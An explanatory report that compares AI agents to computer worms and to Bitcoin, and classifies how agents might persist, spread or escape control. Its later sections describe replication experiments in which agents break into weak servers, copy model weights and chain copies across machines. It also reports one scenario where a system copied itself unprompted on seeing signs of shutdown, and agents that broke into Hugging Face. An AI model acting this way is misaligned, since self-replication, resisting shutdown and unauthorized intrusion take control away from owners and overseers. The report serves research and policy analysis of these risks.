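# Virus-like and utility-like AI agents: how they persist and spread, and who can stop or answer for them

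## Background: software that spreads and software that runs without an owner

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and memory so that it can act over many steps toward a goal. Most agents work for a person or organisation, called their principal, who can switch them off. Some could keep running after the people who started them have lost control or left. A virus-like agent would copy itself onto machines without their owners' consent. A utility-like agent would run as an ongoing service that pays for its machines or gets them free. Both ideas are older than today's AI. A computer worm escaped its author's control in 1988, and the Bitcoin payment network has run since 2009 without a company operating it.

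### Models, weights, harnesses and compute

A language model takes in text and produces text, one fragment at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its output is good. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

A model's file size is its number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes. Engineers can compress each weight to half a byte, which shrinks the file to 13.5 gigabytes but lowers the model's quality somewhat. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company published in 2025, has 671 billion weights, so even at one byte each it takes up about 670 gigabytes.

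Compute means the processors and memory on which a model runs. The weights have to be in fast memory while the model runs, and the processors carry out billions of multiplications for every fragment of text. A small model no longer needs much compute. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the example of a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a compressed model of 27 billion parameters. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs a server full of specialised processors, which most users rent from a cloud company.

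A model on its own answers once and stops. The software that turns it into an agent is called a harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit.

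Engineers have not settled what else the word "harness" covers, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives the strictest definition, which requires a loop of reasoning, action and observation, a set of tools, some management of what the model sees at each step, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. The last requirement makes sense for commercial products but fits badly with agents that run without permission, because a builder can leave out every control and still have something that acts. For such agents, it is more useful to define the harness more widely, as the software, instructions, memory and tool access around a model, with or without limits.

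The harness also determines when an agent may stop (*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, 2026). An agent can therefore run indefinitely on an ordinary model if its harness has no stopping rule and its machine stays on. A harness can also work with different models. De Macedo treats switching between them as normal engineering, so an agent's instructions and memory can outlast the model it started with.

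Who can stop an agent depends heavily on how its harness reaches the model. Often the harness sends each request over the internet to a company that keeps the weights private, runs the model on its own compute and bills an account. OpenAI sells access to its main models this way. The company can inspect and filter the requests, and if it closes the account, the agent loses its model. Anyone can instead run their own copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen. A thief could do the same with stolen weights. No model provider can then filter the agent's requests or cut off its access. Hu and Rong describe the release of weights as irreversible, which seems right, since a developer cannot recall a file that strangers have downloaded, altered and passed on.

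### Software that spreads

The term "computer virus" dates from 1983. Fred Cohen, then a student at the University of Southern California, realised during a class that a program that copied itself into other programs would spread like a disease. His teacher, Leonard Adleman, suggested the name, according to USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program able to infect others "by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself".

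His simplest example searches for an uninfected program file, attaches itself to the front and then lets the original program run as usual. The user notices at most a slight delay. When a second user runs the infected file, the virus can spread to that person's files too, and then to those of anyone who shares programs with either user, directly or through others.

Cohen also showed that no detector can recognise every virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the result is "not a virus", so either verdict would be wrong. Detectors can still catch most viruses, and commercial ones do. Cohen considered only isolation provably safe, but few users of a network would accept it.

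Cohen did not count as viruses programs that merely travel through networks, which are usually called worms. A worm is a complete program that moves from machine to machine by itself, while a virus needs a file or another program to carry it. IEEE's *Computer viruses* includes the need for a carrier in its definition of a virus. People commonly ignore the difference, and most of the agents they compare to viruses would strictly be worms.

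Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote the first worm to cause widespread trouble on the Internet. According to the federal appeals court ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was by releasing a program that would spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. He gave it four ways into a machine: flaws in two common network programs, a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password, and password guessing.

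Morris had each arriving copy of the worm check whether another was already on the machine, because several copies would slow the machine down and make the worm easier to notice. He feared that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely answer "yes", so he had it copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often machines would be checked. An infected machine that was checked seventy times would acquire about ten extra copies, each of which went on to probe other machines. Shutting a computer down killed the worm on it, but people did that only once every week or two, far too seldom to stop copies from accumulating.

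On 2 November 1988, Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. He soon saw that it was multiplying much faster than he had planned. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help. University programmers worked out repairs by the following night, and most sites were clean by the end of the week.

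Nobody officially counted the machines the worm infected, in part because no organisation was responsible for the Internet as a whole. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, traced the often-repeated figure of 6,000 to an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected, which somebody had then applied to the whole Internet of about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated between 1,000 and 3,000.

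A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and the trial court sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he meant to cause damage. The Second Circuit ruled that his intent to enter computers without authorisation was enough. The case was easier because a known person had written the break-in methods and deliberately set them going, which may not be true of cases involving AI agents.

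Morris's worm was gone from most sites within days, but Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, lasted for years after its makers lost control of it. Conficker built a botnet, a network of infected machines that are controlled remotely. It entered through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but roughly a third of machines still had the flaw in January 2009.

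To receive orders, every infected machine generated the same list of 250 random-looking internet addresses each day and tried to contact them. The worm's author needed to register only one of them, so defenders had to block all 250. The Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers, did so with few lapses. When a new version raised the number to 50,000 addresses a day, the group blocked most of those too. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that members regarded cutting off the author as their greatest success and not cleaning the infected machines as their greatest failure.

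The size of that failure became clear later, because the defenders had pointed the blocked addresses at their own servers, which recorded every infected machine that contacted them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed these records up to September 2014 and found nearly a million machines still infected, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet years earlier. National clean-up centres had made no visible difference, and infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. Asghari and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be that some internet providers did not think a disarmed botnet was worth the effort of cleaning up. The worm was still spreading in 2017, when the security company Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million successful infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading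 despite being nearly 10 years old*. That figure covers infections over a year, so it does not mean that the botnet had grown since 2014.

### Software that runs without an owner

Conficker lasted because owners neglected their machines. Bitcoin has lasted because people choose to run it, and its design gives them a reason to.

A payment system needs a ledger that shows who has what. A bank keeps its own ledger, and a court or a bankruptcy can close the bank. Bitcoin, which an unknown person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched in January 2009, keeps its ledger on thousands of computers instead of in one central place. Each computer holds a full copy and checks every new payment against the same published rules. Payments enter the ledger in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. Each block contains a short mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, which links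 the blocks into a chain called the blockchain. Anyone who altered an old payment would break the link to everything after it.

Computers called miners race to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses. The winner adds the block and collects newly created bitcoins, along with fees from the people making payments. The other computers check the block and accept the valid chain with the most work behind it. To rewrite the ledger, a cheat would have to redo that work faster than the honest miners could extend the chain.

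The mining reward makes an operator unnecessary. Nakamoto stopped taking part around 2011, and the network kept running. The software adjusts the difficulty of the mining puzzle roughly every two weeks, so when miners leave, the puzzle becomes easier and those who remain can keep producing blocks. Bitcoin would stop if everyone running it switched off their machines, but it doesn't depend on any particular person, so an authority has nobody to order to shut the whole network down.

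Later blockchains extended the method from payments to programs. A smart contract is a program published on a blockchain, most often Ethereum, which opened in 2015. It has an address and can hold money. Anyone can call it by sending a transaction with a fee. Each computer on the network then runs the code, arrives at the same result and records it in its copy of the ledger. A contract might hold a buyer's deposit, pay the seller once the buyer confirms delivery, and return the money if thirty days pass and the buyer asks for it back.

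Nobody, including the author, can change a smart contract's code after it is deployed unless the author built in a way to do so. Hu and Rong cite Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that kept operating after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison. A smart contract does nothing until somebody calls it and pays the fee, and the only information it has about the outside world is what people put on the blockchain. Because so many computers repeat every step, heavy calculation is far too expensive, which rules out running a large language model inside an ordinary smart contract. An agent can therefore keep its money and its rules on a blockchain but has to run its model somewhere else.

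### What an AI agent changes

Morris's worm had four ways of breaking into a computer and could not devise others. Conficker adapted only because its author kept issuing new versions, and once defenders had cut the author off, the remaining copies went on using the methods they already had. A smart contract is equally rigid, since its code covers only the events its author foresaw. An AI agent can try a new approach when one fails, because the harness feeds the result back to the model, which can then propose something else. In principle, an agent could look for another flaw when an administrator repairs the first, with no author to help it. An agent running a service could move to another cloud company after losing its account, or look for new customers when the old ones leave. This flexibility also makes an agent harder to predict, because nobody can work out what it will do next from a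 file of weights, the way anyone can read Bitcoin's rules in advance.

Computing requirements, by contrast, make an AI agent harder to spread than a worm. A worm is a small file, seldom more than a few megabytes, and Morris designed his to use so little processing time that nobody would notice. At 100 megabits per second, the 54-gigabyte model described earlier takes over an hour to copy, and DeepSeek-R1 takes about fifteen hours. The receiving machine then needs enough memory to run the model, and most of the computers that Conficker infected had too little. The machine's owner may also well notice the slowdown. Hu and Rong expect the hardware requirement to keep falling as engineers make models more efficient.

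An agent could avoid copying a model's weights by copying only its harness and memory and calling a company's model over the internet. Its copies would be as small as an ordinary worm, but the company could disable all of them by closing the accounts they use. An agent that runs as a service also has to keep paying for compute. Bitcoin pays its miners in coins that its own rules create, but an agent has to earn, or be given, money that a seller of compute will accept.

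## What makes an agent virus-like or utility-like

A virus-like agent persists mainly by placing working copies of itself on hosts without their owners' consent. A host is any machine or account on which an agent, or part of one, runs. A utility-like agent persists as a standing service on resources that it pays for or that others give it, and nobody has to keep it running. These are working labels, and published classifications mostly use other distinctions.

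A copy counts as working only if it can act, so a stolen file of weights on a disk does not make an agent virus-like. Because the definition includes the word "mainly", an agent that rents ninety-nine machines and has broken into one can still be utility-like. A service here means anything that brings in resources, including trading for profit without customers. Ordinary commercial chatbots are not utility-like, because a company's staff fund and maintain them every day.

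Whether an agent is virus-like or utility-like depends on whether the owners of its host machines consented, and on whether it lasts by multiplying or because people pay for it and rely on it. The two tend to go together, because an agent that takes machines without consent is likely to lose them and needs spares, while one that pays for its hosting can stay where it is. But an agent can be virus-like in one respect and utility-like in the other. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post from the GPT-4 period, describes an AI that spreads from computer to computer "like a particularly intelligent virus". To reach each new computer, though, it opens an account with Amazon's cloud service, pays for a machine and installs its weights there, so it multiplies with the owner's consent. Conversely, an agent could run a popular service from a single hijacked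 server, without consent and without multiplying.

Consent is sometimes hard to judge. A cloud company that accepts a stolen card has agreed to rent out a machine, but it would close the account if it knew the card was stolen, so agreement obtained by fraud should not count. A company that rents machines anonymously for cryptocurrency and asks no questions has agreed to much more.

### Four tests

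Four tests help show how virus-like or utility-like an agent is. Each involves imagining that the agent loses some form of support and judging whether the agent as a whole would keep running, even if the copy on a particular machine stopped.

Virus-like and utility-like agents both keep running after their operator, the person who started them and looks after them, disappears. Most agents soon stop in that situation, because nobody renews their accounts or restarts them after a crash.

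If a host's owner objects and wipes the machine, a virus-like agent keeps running on its other hosts and may return through the same security flaw. A utility-like agent has to find another host that will accept it, and it stops if it can't move.

Another test is whether the agent can keep running after one provider cuts it off. A provider here is a company whose service the whole agent depends on, such as the company that runs its model or handles its payments. An agent with copies on a thousand hijacked machines can survive an objection from any machine's owner and still fail this test if all the copies call one company's model. A cloud company that owns all of an agent's machines is both host and provider, so the two tests give the same answer.

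The best test for telling the two kinds apart is whether the agent depends on people wanting its service. If nobody wants it, a utility-like agent loses its income or its donated machines and stops once its savings run out, while a virus-like agent can keep running because it never relied on that demand.

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes a spectrum of "infrastructural hardness", meaning how strongly the systems underneath an agent resist intervention or collapse. A program that thousands of computers run on a blockchain is much harder to stop than one on a single rented server. It therefore helps to ask how many parties would have to act together to stop an agent, and how long it would last if they did.

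| Case | Operator disappears | A host's owner objects | One provider cuts it off | Nobody wants its service | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Continues | Continues on other machines | Continues, as it used no such provider | Continues | Virus-like |
| Bitcoin | Continues | Continues on other machines | Continues | Stops | Utility-like |
| Personal assistant left running | Continues until a payment fails or the machine breaks | Stops | Stops, unless it can use another model | Continues until a payment fails | Neither |
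| Trading agent whose owner has died | Continues while it earns enough | Stops, unless it can move | Stops, unless it can switch | Stops when trading no longer pays | Utility-like |
| Paid service that begins to take compute without permission | Continues | Continues on other machines | Continues if the machines it has taken are enough | Continues if the machines it has taken are enough | Moving from utility-like to virus-like |

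The Morris worm is the clearest example of the virus-like pattern and Bitcoin of the utility-like one, though neither is an AI agent. Bitcoin also shows that a utility can multiply, since thousands of computer owners have chosen to run its software. The theoretical biologist Alex Washburne writes in the newsletter essay *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* that human tools have always spread this way, and gives the example of the obsidian blade and its descendants, from swords to butter knives. People made more of these tools because they were useful, and a tool stops spreading this way when it is no longer useful.

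The personal assistant is harder to classify. Mint's *Moltbook and the day the AI agents started a club* describes an open-source assistant designed by the Austrian engineer Peter Steinberger. It often runs on the user's computer, where it opens files, browses the web, sends emails and does chores while the user sleeps. If the user fell seriously ill, such an assistant might go on answering emails for months, even though nobody wanted its work, because an ordinary harness doesn't check whether anyone still reads the output. But it would depend on one person's recurring payments and would stop when the card expired, so it is neither virus-like nor utility-like.

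In the meantime, the assistant would still have its owner's passwords. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats keeping credentials or permissions after the original interaction as a separate form of persistence, alongside others such as keeping a memory or resuming a task. It argues that none of these forms gives an agent a legitimate right to go on acting. By the time a scheduled agent changes a live system again, the rules may be different, its assumptions may no longer hold, and its actions may affect new people.

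The trading agent needs no such help if it controls its own funds and pays for its server out of its profits. If its owner dies, nothing the software can detect changes. It has no customers, so the demand test is whether it still makes money in the market. But it may depend on one server or one account, and anyone who can close that server or account can stop the agent, however much money it has.

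Whether a paid service is virus-like depends largely on what it does with the compute it takes. A translation site that rents its machines might find someone else's unprotected server. If it only sends calculations there, it is stealing compute, but it has not put a working copy of itself on the server. If it installs a copy that can run the whole service, part of the agent is virus-like, and the whole agent becomes virus-like once it could survive on such machines alone.

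### Self-sovereign and rogue agents

Agents are often called "persistent" even when they could not survive the loss of their operator. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) counts any agentic system as persistent if it operates over long periods and accumulates experience, and notes that software services were running for long periods well before AI agents. An agent can meet this definition and still stop as soon as someone closes its account.

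Self-sovereignty is a much more demanding idea. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define it by four properties:

- Operational independence means that the agent can carry out tasks, run programs and use online services with nobody supervising it in real time.
- Resource autonomy means that it can acquire, manage and spend enough money, compute credit or paid services to sustain itself without a fixed human sponsor.
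- Persistence means that it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability means that it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as conditions change.

Qu and colleagues expect agents to acquire these properties in four levels. A Level 1 agent uses tools, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and compute and can shut it down by withdrawing them. A Level 2 agent holds its own money and its expected earnings cover its costs, but it still depends on a particular host or account. A Level 3 agent can start itself on new machines, transferring its keys, instructions and memory, so it can survive the loss of any one machine. A Level 4 agent also revises its own strategies and code, tests the changes and puts them into use.

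An agent is already utility-like at Level 2, even though a single cloud company may still be able to stop it. Virus-like agents fit the levels less well, because Qu and colleagues put earning money before making copies. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept worm that runs on stolen compute, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing and the worm needs no commercial AI company. Such a worm has resource autonomy only if stealing counts as acquiring. The definition's wording allows that reading, although the methods Qu and colleagues describe all involve earning and buying.

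Qu and colleagues confine their analysis to agents whose developers set the overall goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, although the name suggests an agent that chooses its own purposes. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, interprets two of the properties more strongly. He takes operational independence to include deciding what to do, and persistence to mean moving weights and the code that runs them from one infrastructure provider to another. Under the original definition, an agent could qualify without holding any model weights itself, by paying for access to models through services that accept cryptocurrency.

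Ball also argues that being rogue is different from being sovereign. A rogue agent acts outside what its principal authorised, wherever it runs. He points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face were rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, where someone could have cut the power. An agent could be sovereign without being rogue if its developer deliberately released it to support itself and it did so lawfully. Ball says he has met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents.

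He uses "rogue" somewhat inconsistently, first for agents that act without human approval and later in the essay for the sovereign agents that authorities should crack down on. The two meanings diverge once an agent has no principal left. Nobody can then authorise or forbid what it does, so one can only compare its conduct with its original instructions, but it can still break the law or harm people.

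Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws perhaps the closest published distinction to that between virus-like and utility-like agents. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, he calls the agents that escaped their restrictions in security tests in the summer of 2026 "persistent agents". He reserves "sovereign agents" for agents that could obtain compute, copy themselves across networks and resist attempts to stop them. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarises the contrast as one between agents that go rogue on a task and agents that never stop. Hayum separates agents by whether anyone can stop them, so his sovereign agents could be virus-like, utility-like or a mixture.

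### Replication and scaling

Replication means making a new working copy that can act, and copy itself, without the first. Qu and colleagues similarly distinguish reproduction from "mere scaling" by requiring each new instance to run independently and be able to earn, adapt and reproduce. A company that starts ten thousand copies of its agent has scaled it, but those copies can't do this. A control program starts them when demand rises and shuts them down when it falls, and they all run on the company's account. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone can still stop them.

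Agents that start other agents are harder to classify. An agent may divide a large job among helpers that stop when the job is done. If the helpers also have the password to a cloud account, they might rent machines and start helpers of their own. One way to check is to switch off the original agent, along with any program that manages the helpers, and see whether the helpers keep running and start more.

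It also matters who controls the money. Qu and colleagues compare copies of an agent that share a wallet set up by their developer with copies that each have their own. The developer can limit the work and further copying of agents that share a wallet by withdrawing the funds, but can't do this to agents with separate wallets. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier, because the income gives people a reason to build such agents. If they are right, some of the first agents to replicate will still have a person who can cut off their money.

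### How an agent can change kind

A utility-like agent can become virus-like in small steps. Mint reports that Steinberger's assistant once received a voice message, which he had never taught it to process. It found a program on the computer that could convert the audio, then used a saved password for an OpenAI transcription service to read the message and reply. This did no harm, and the password was on Steinberger's own machine. But the agent used the password because it was available and the task required it. An agent that treated other people's unprotected servers the same way would be taking compute without consent, even if nobody had built it to break into anything.

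Money could push agents in the same direction. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that starts out harmless but aims for steady revenue may find that illegal work pays better and drift towards it. Ball expects competition among agents to push the pay for online odd jobs down to subsistence level. Running a large model is expensive, so an agent whose income falls could keep running by using compute it doesn't pay for. This is still a prediction. The cases Qu and colleagues cite, in which language models were used for spam, phishing and other manipulation, do not show a lawful agent turning to crime on its own. Qu and colleagues also think training a model to respect legal and ethical limits would make the drift less likely, but would not rule it out.

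A virus-like agent could also become more utility-like. If it keeps losing hijacked machines as their owners repair them, it could use whatever money it has to rent more dependable ones. Some agents would be mixed from the start. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and call on an outside model to do their thinking. Such an agent could be virus-like in keeping its files on machines without the owners' knowledge, but utility-like in getting its model through a properly paid account.

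An agent may move from one category to the other without changing its behavior. If a university lends machines to a public service and later withdraws permission, any copies of the agent that stay on those machines are running without consent. A classification therefore needs a date and has to reflect what the hosts' owners accept on that date.

### The trouble with biological comparisons

People in this debate often compare AI agents to living things. Ball likens the arrival of self-sovereign agents to that of a new species in an ecosystem. Anthropic researchers compared the slow spread of small AI models between household devices to the growth of slime moulds, which have no centre and grow outward from every place they have reached, according to ČT24's *AI by mohla napadat i chytré spotřebiče, varuje Anthropic*. This comparison concerns only the pattern of spread, but words such as "virus"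 and "species" can imply more, including contagion on contact. An AI worm still needs a way into each device, permission to run, enough compute and a connection, as UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) notes.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry disputes a deeper assumption, that AI systems have something like a drive to survive. He argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. The goals of evolved creatures are bundles of fixed drives, tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse towards self-preservation, whereas the goals of software are narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no interest in continuing to exist. He attributes the difference to selection. A gene's future depends on how well it gets itself copied, but a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its spread does not depend on deception.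 He says these systems would sit idle indefinitely without a request.

Boudry is right about a model on its own but less convincing about an agent, whose harness can keep calling the model for as long as the machine stays on. Also, neither definition given here requires a drive. The Morris worm spread because its author programmed it to, not because it wished to survive. Still, the objection is a useful warning against predicting an agent's behavior from what an animal would do in its place.

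One reply is that persistence can follow from almost any long-running goal. Ball argues that a capable agent may protect its access to compute, money and copies of itself simply because losing them would prevent it from finishing its task, and that it needs no consciousness to do this. According to Digi24, Hayum thinks an agent could become sovereign in three ways: somebody tells it to survive, its task is so long or difficult that the work never ends, or it concludes that continuing to exist is the best way to complete its mission. None of these requires a survival instinct, and only the last depends on the agent's own reasoning about survival.

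This reply explains why an agent might protect itself, but not how often agents will. According to Ball, the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't copy their weights or look for replacement compute, which would have been rational if they had been trying to survive a shutdown. Capable agents can evidently break into other people's systems to pursue a goal without trying to preserve themselves.

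Self-protecting behaviour can also become common through selection, without anyone designing it. If agents copy themselves with small differences, those that happen to avoid removal will leave more copies. Boudry acknowledges in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that evolution experiments with simple programs have already produced parasites, deception and arms races, though researchers kept those programs safely confined. He accepts that millions of rounds of selection in the wild could create systems with real drives and an instinct for self-preservation.

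How long that would take depends on what the agent has to copy. ČT24 reports that an AI virus on household devices might need several days to copy itself from one device to the next. Even at one day per copy, a million successive generations would take about 2,700 years. An agent consisting of a few text files might copy itself in a minute, so a million generations would take less than two years. Agents that deliberately rewrite their own instructions might need far fewer generations than organisms that rely on random mutation. Boudry doubts that today's AI systems want anything, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents because a virus can do a great deal of damage without wanting anything.

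## Agents that copy a whole model onto other machines

Virus-like agents that carry their own model would be the hardest to switch off, because no model provider can cut off their access to it. To copy itself, such an agent has to obtain the model's weights and a host with enough memory for them, start a working copy there and keep it running.

Obtaining the weights is the hardest stage for an agent built on a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. The agent would have to break into the developer's systems and copy out a very large file unnoticed. None of the experiments described here tested this with a company's real weights.

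When an agent copies an open-weight model, the hard part is running it on the new machine. Household devices and most ordinary computers don't have enough memory. On a well-equipped server, the main barrier is starting the copy, because the agent has to install software that fits that server's processor. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's research, describes how mismatched versions, missing drivers and memory errors can take human programmers hours to fix, and identifies this as the step where automated attempts get stuck.

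Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. Most researchers studying these stages tell an agent to copy itself and observe how far it gets, which measures only capability. That is enough to judge the danger from someone who deliberately releases a worm, because that person supplies the intention, but an agent would need both capability and propensity to escape on its own initiative.

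### Early tests

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous capabilities, published *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. It divides replication into obtaining resources, extracting model weights, copying the model onto compute and staying there for long periods. The best performer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Requiring only one success in ten attempts is a lenient standard for most software, but less so for a worm, which can spread even if most of its attempts fail.

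The models could rent machines from cloud companies, write self-spreading programs, and extract weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up copies that kept running. The Institute (AISI) cautioned that success on every component task would not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later reported that success on such tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60%. These results measure only the models' capability on the component tasks.

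*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark from that September, pointed to similar weaknesses in the open and closed models of the time, which had trouble retaining information over a long task and making decisions when several agents worked together.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process instead. For their first, unreviewed paper, they ran ten trials on each of two models. Meta's model made a working copy of itself in 50% of its trials and Alibaba's in 90%, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*. In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues extended the test to 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The systems all used the same harness, but nearly all had different open-weight models. The researchers counted a trial as successful only if the copy ran separately, answered requests and did not depend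 on the original. Eleven of the 32 systems managed this.

Larger models did better, with a success rate of 10% at 14 billion parameters and 70% at 123 billion. A 14-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer. Pan and colleagues mostly left out closed models, because a copy of an agent that calls GPT would still stop working if OpenAI switched off the server.

"No human intervention" in the title means that nobody helped once the trial had begun. The researchers told each system to replicate itself but gave it no procedure to follow. The target was a software container in their own laboratory that the system could access, so it did not have to find or break into a stranger's machine. BGR objected that the models had simply followed orders, which is a fair description of the main experiment. The experiment shows that open models from 2024 could transfer themselves to a prepared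 machine and start up there.

Pan and colleagues were instead disputing OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conclusion that the risk was minimal, which the companies had based on testing their own models on separate replication tasks. The Fudan team argued that installing an open-source model, one of those tasks, is less serious than producing a copy with all the original's abilities, because only the full copy could go on to replicate. They also published their harness, whereas the companies had not described theirs in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

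The study also included some evidence on propensity. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and in some runs it copied itself without being told to. The researchers had set up the scenario so that a shutdown would prevent the system from achieving a long-term goal. They showed that this can happen, but their result is little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. In another scenario, they told the system to avoid termination, so it was again following instructions when it tried to survive.

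### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group in the United States, added the step that had been missing, breaking into the other machine. With a single instruction, Air and colleagues told an agent to get into another machine through a flaw in its web application, find the login details, and install a complete copy of a model and its harness there. They ran more than 1,000 experiments and counted one as a success if the new copy answered requests.

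The researchers deliberately made the targets easy. Each had a single, simple flaw of a common type and no other defences. The hosts also had the hardware needed to run the model, which in most of the tests with open models was a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. An agent on the real internet would have to search for such machines, and owners tend to watch them closely because the machines are expensive.

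| Model | Weights it copied | Runs in which it refused | Working copies in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
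| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% occurred between two Claude models released nine months apart. Each rate comes from only 36 runs, so the exact values are uncertain, but chance could not plausibly explain so large a difference. The percentages exclude refusals. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to about 72% for Opus 4.6, 15% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B.

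The closed models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, to copy instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude can break into a weak server and install another company's model. If someone released a worm of this kind, Claude would do only the first break-in, and every later generation would run on Qwen and have Qwen's lower success rate. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open ones might achieve once they catch up.

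The open models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% is probably the most worrying result among them, because the model is less than a quarter of the size of Qwen3.5-122B and runs on a single processor. It also performed as well as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released only that March.

Most attempts failed after the agent had broken in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it did not refuse. It then had to start a helper agent to do the copying, and the helper found the model files in only 26% of runs. Qwen3.5-35B gained full control in 36% of its runs but never produced a working copy.

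Palisade tested whether copies could make further copies, using four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine and installed itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different flaw, and the instruction contained no information about the later ones. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment, though the last copy could have continued.

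This chain shows that the process can work over real distances, but not how reliably, and the researchers had set up each machine's address list so that the next target was always easy to find. A repeated laboratory version gives a better idea of reliability. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, with each attempt at a later target starting from a saved copy of an earlier success. Multiplying the three rates gives a single attempt roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through all three targets without retries. Some of the decline may be due to differences between the targets, since Air and colleagues found that the copies mostly kept the original's abilities.

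Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that self-replicating AI was an immediate threat, mainly because moving a model of hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thought it infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate. He was more worried about human attackers who use AI than about AI systems roaming the internet.

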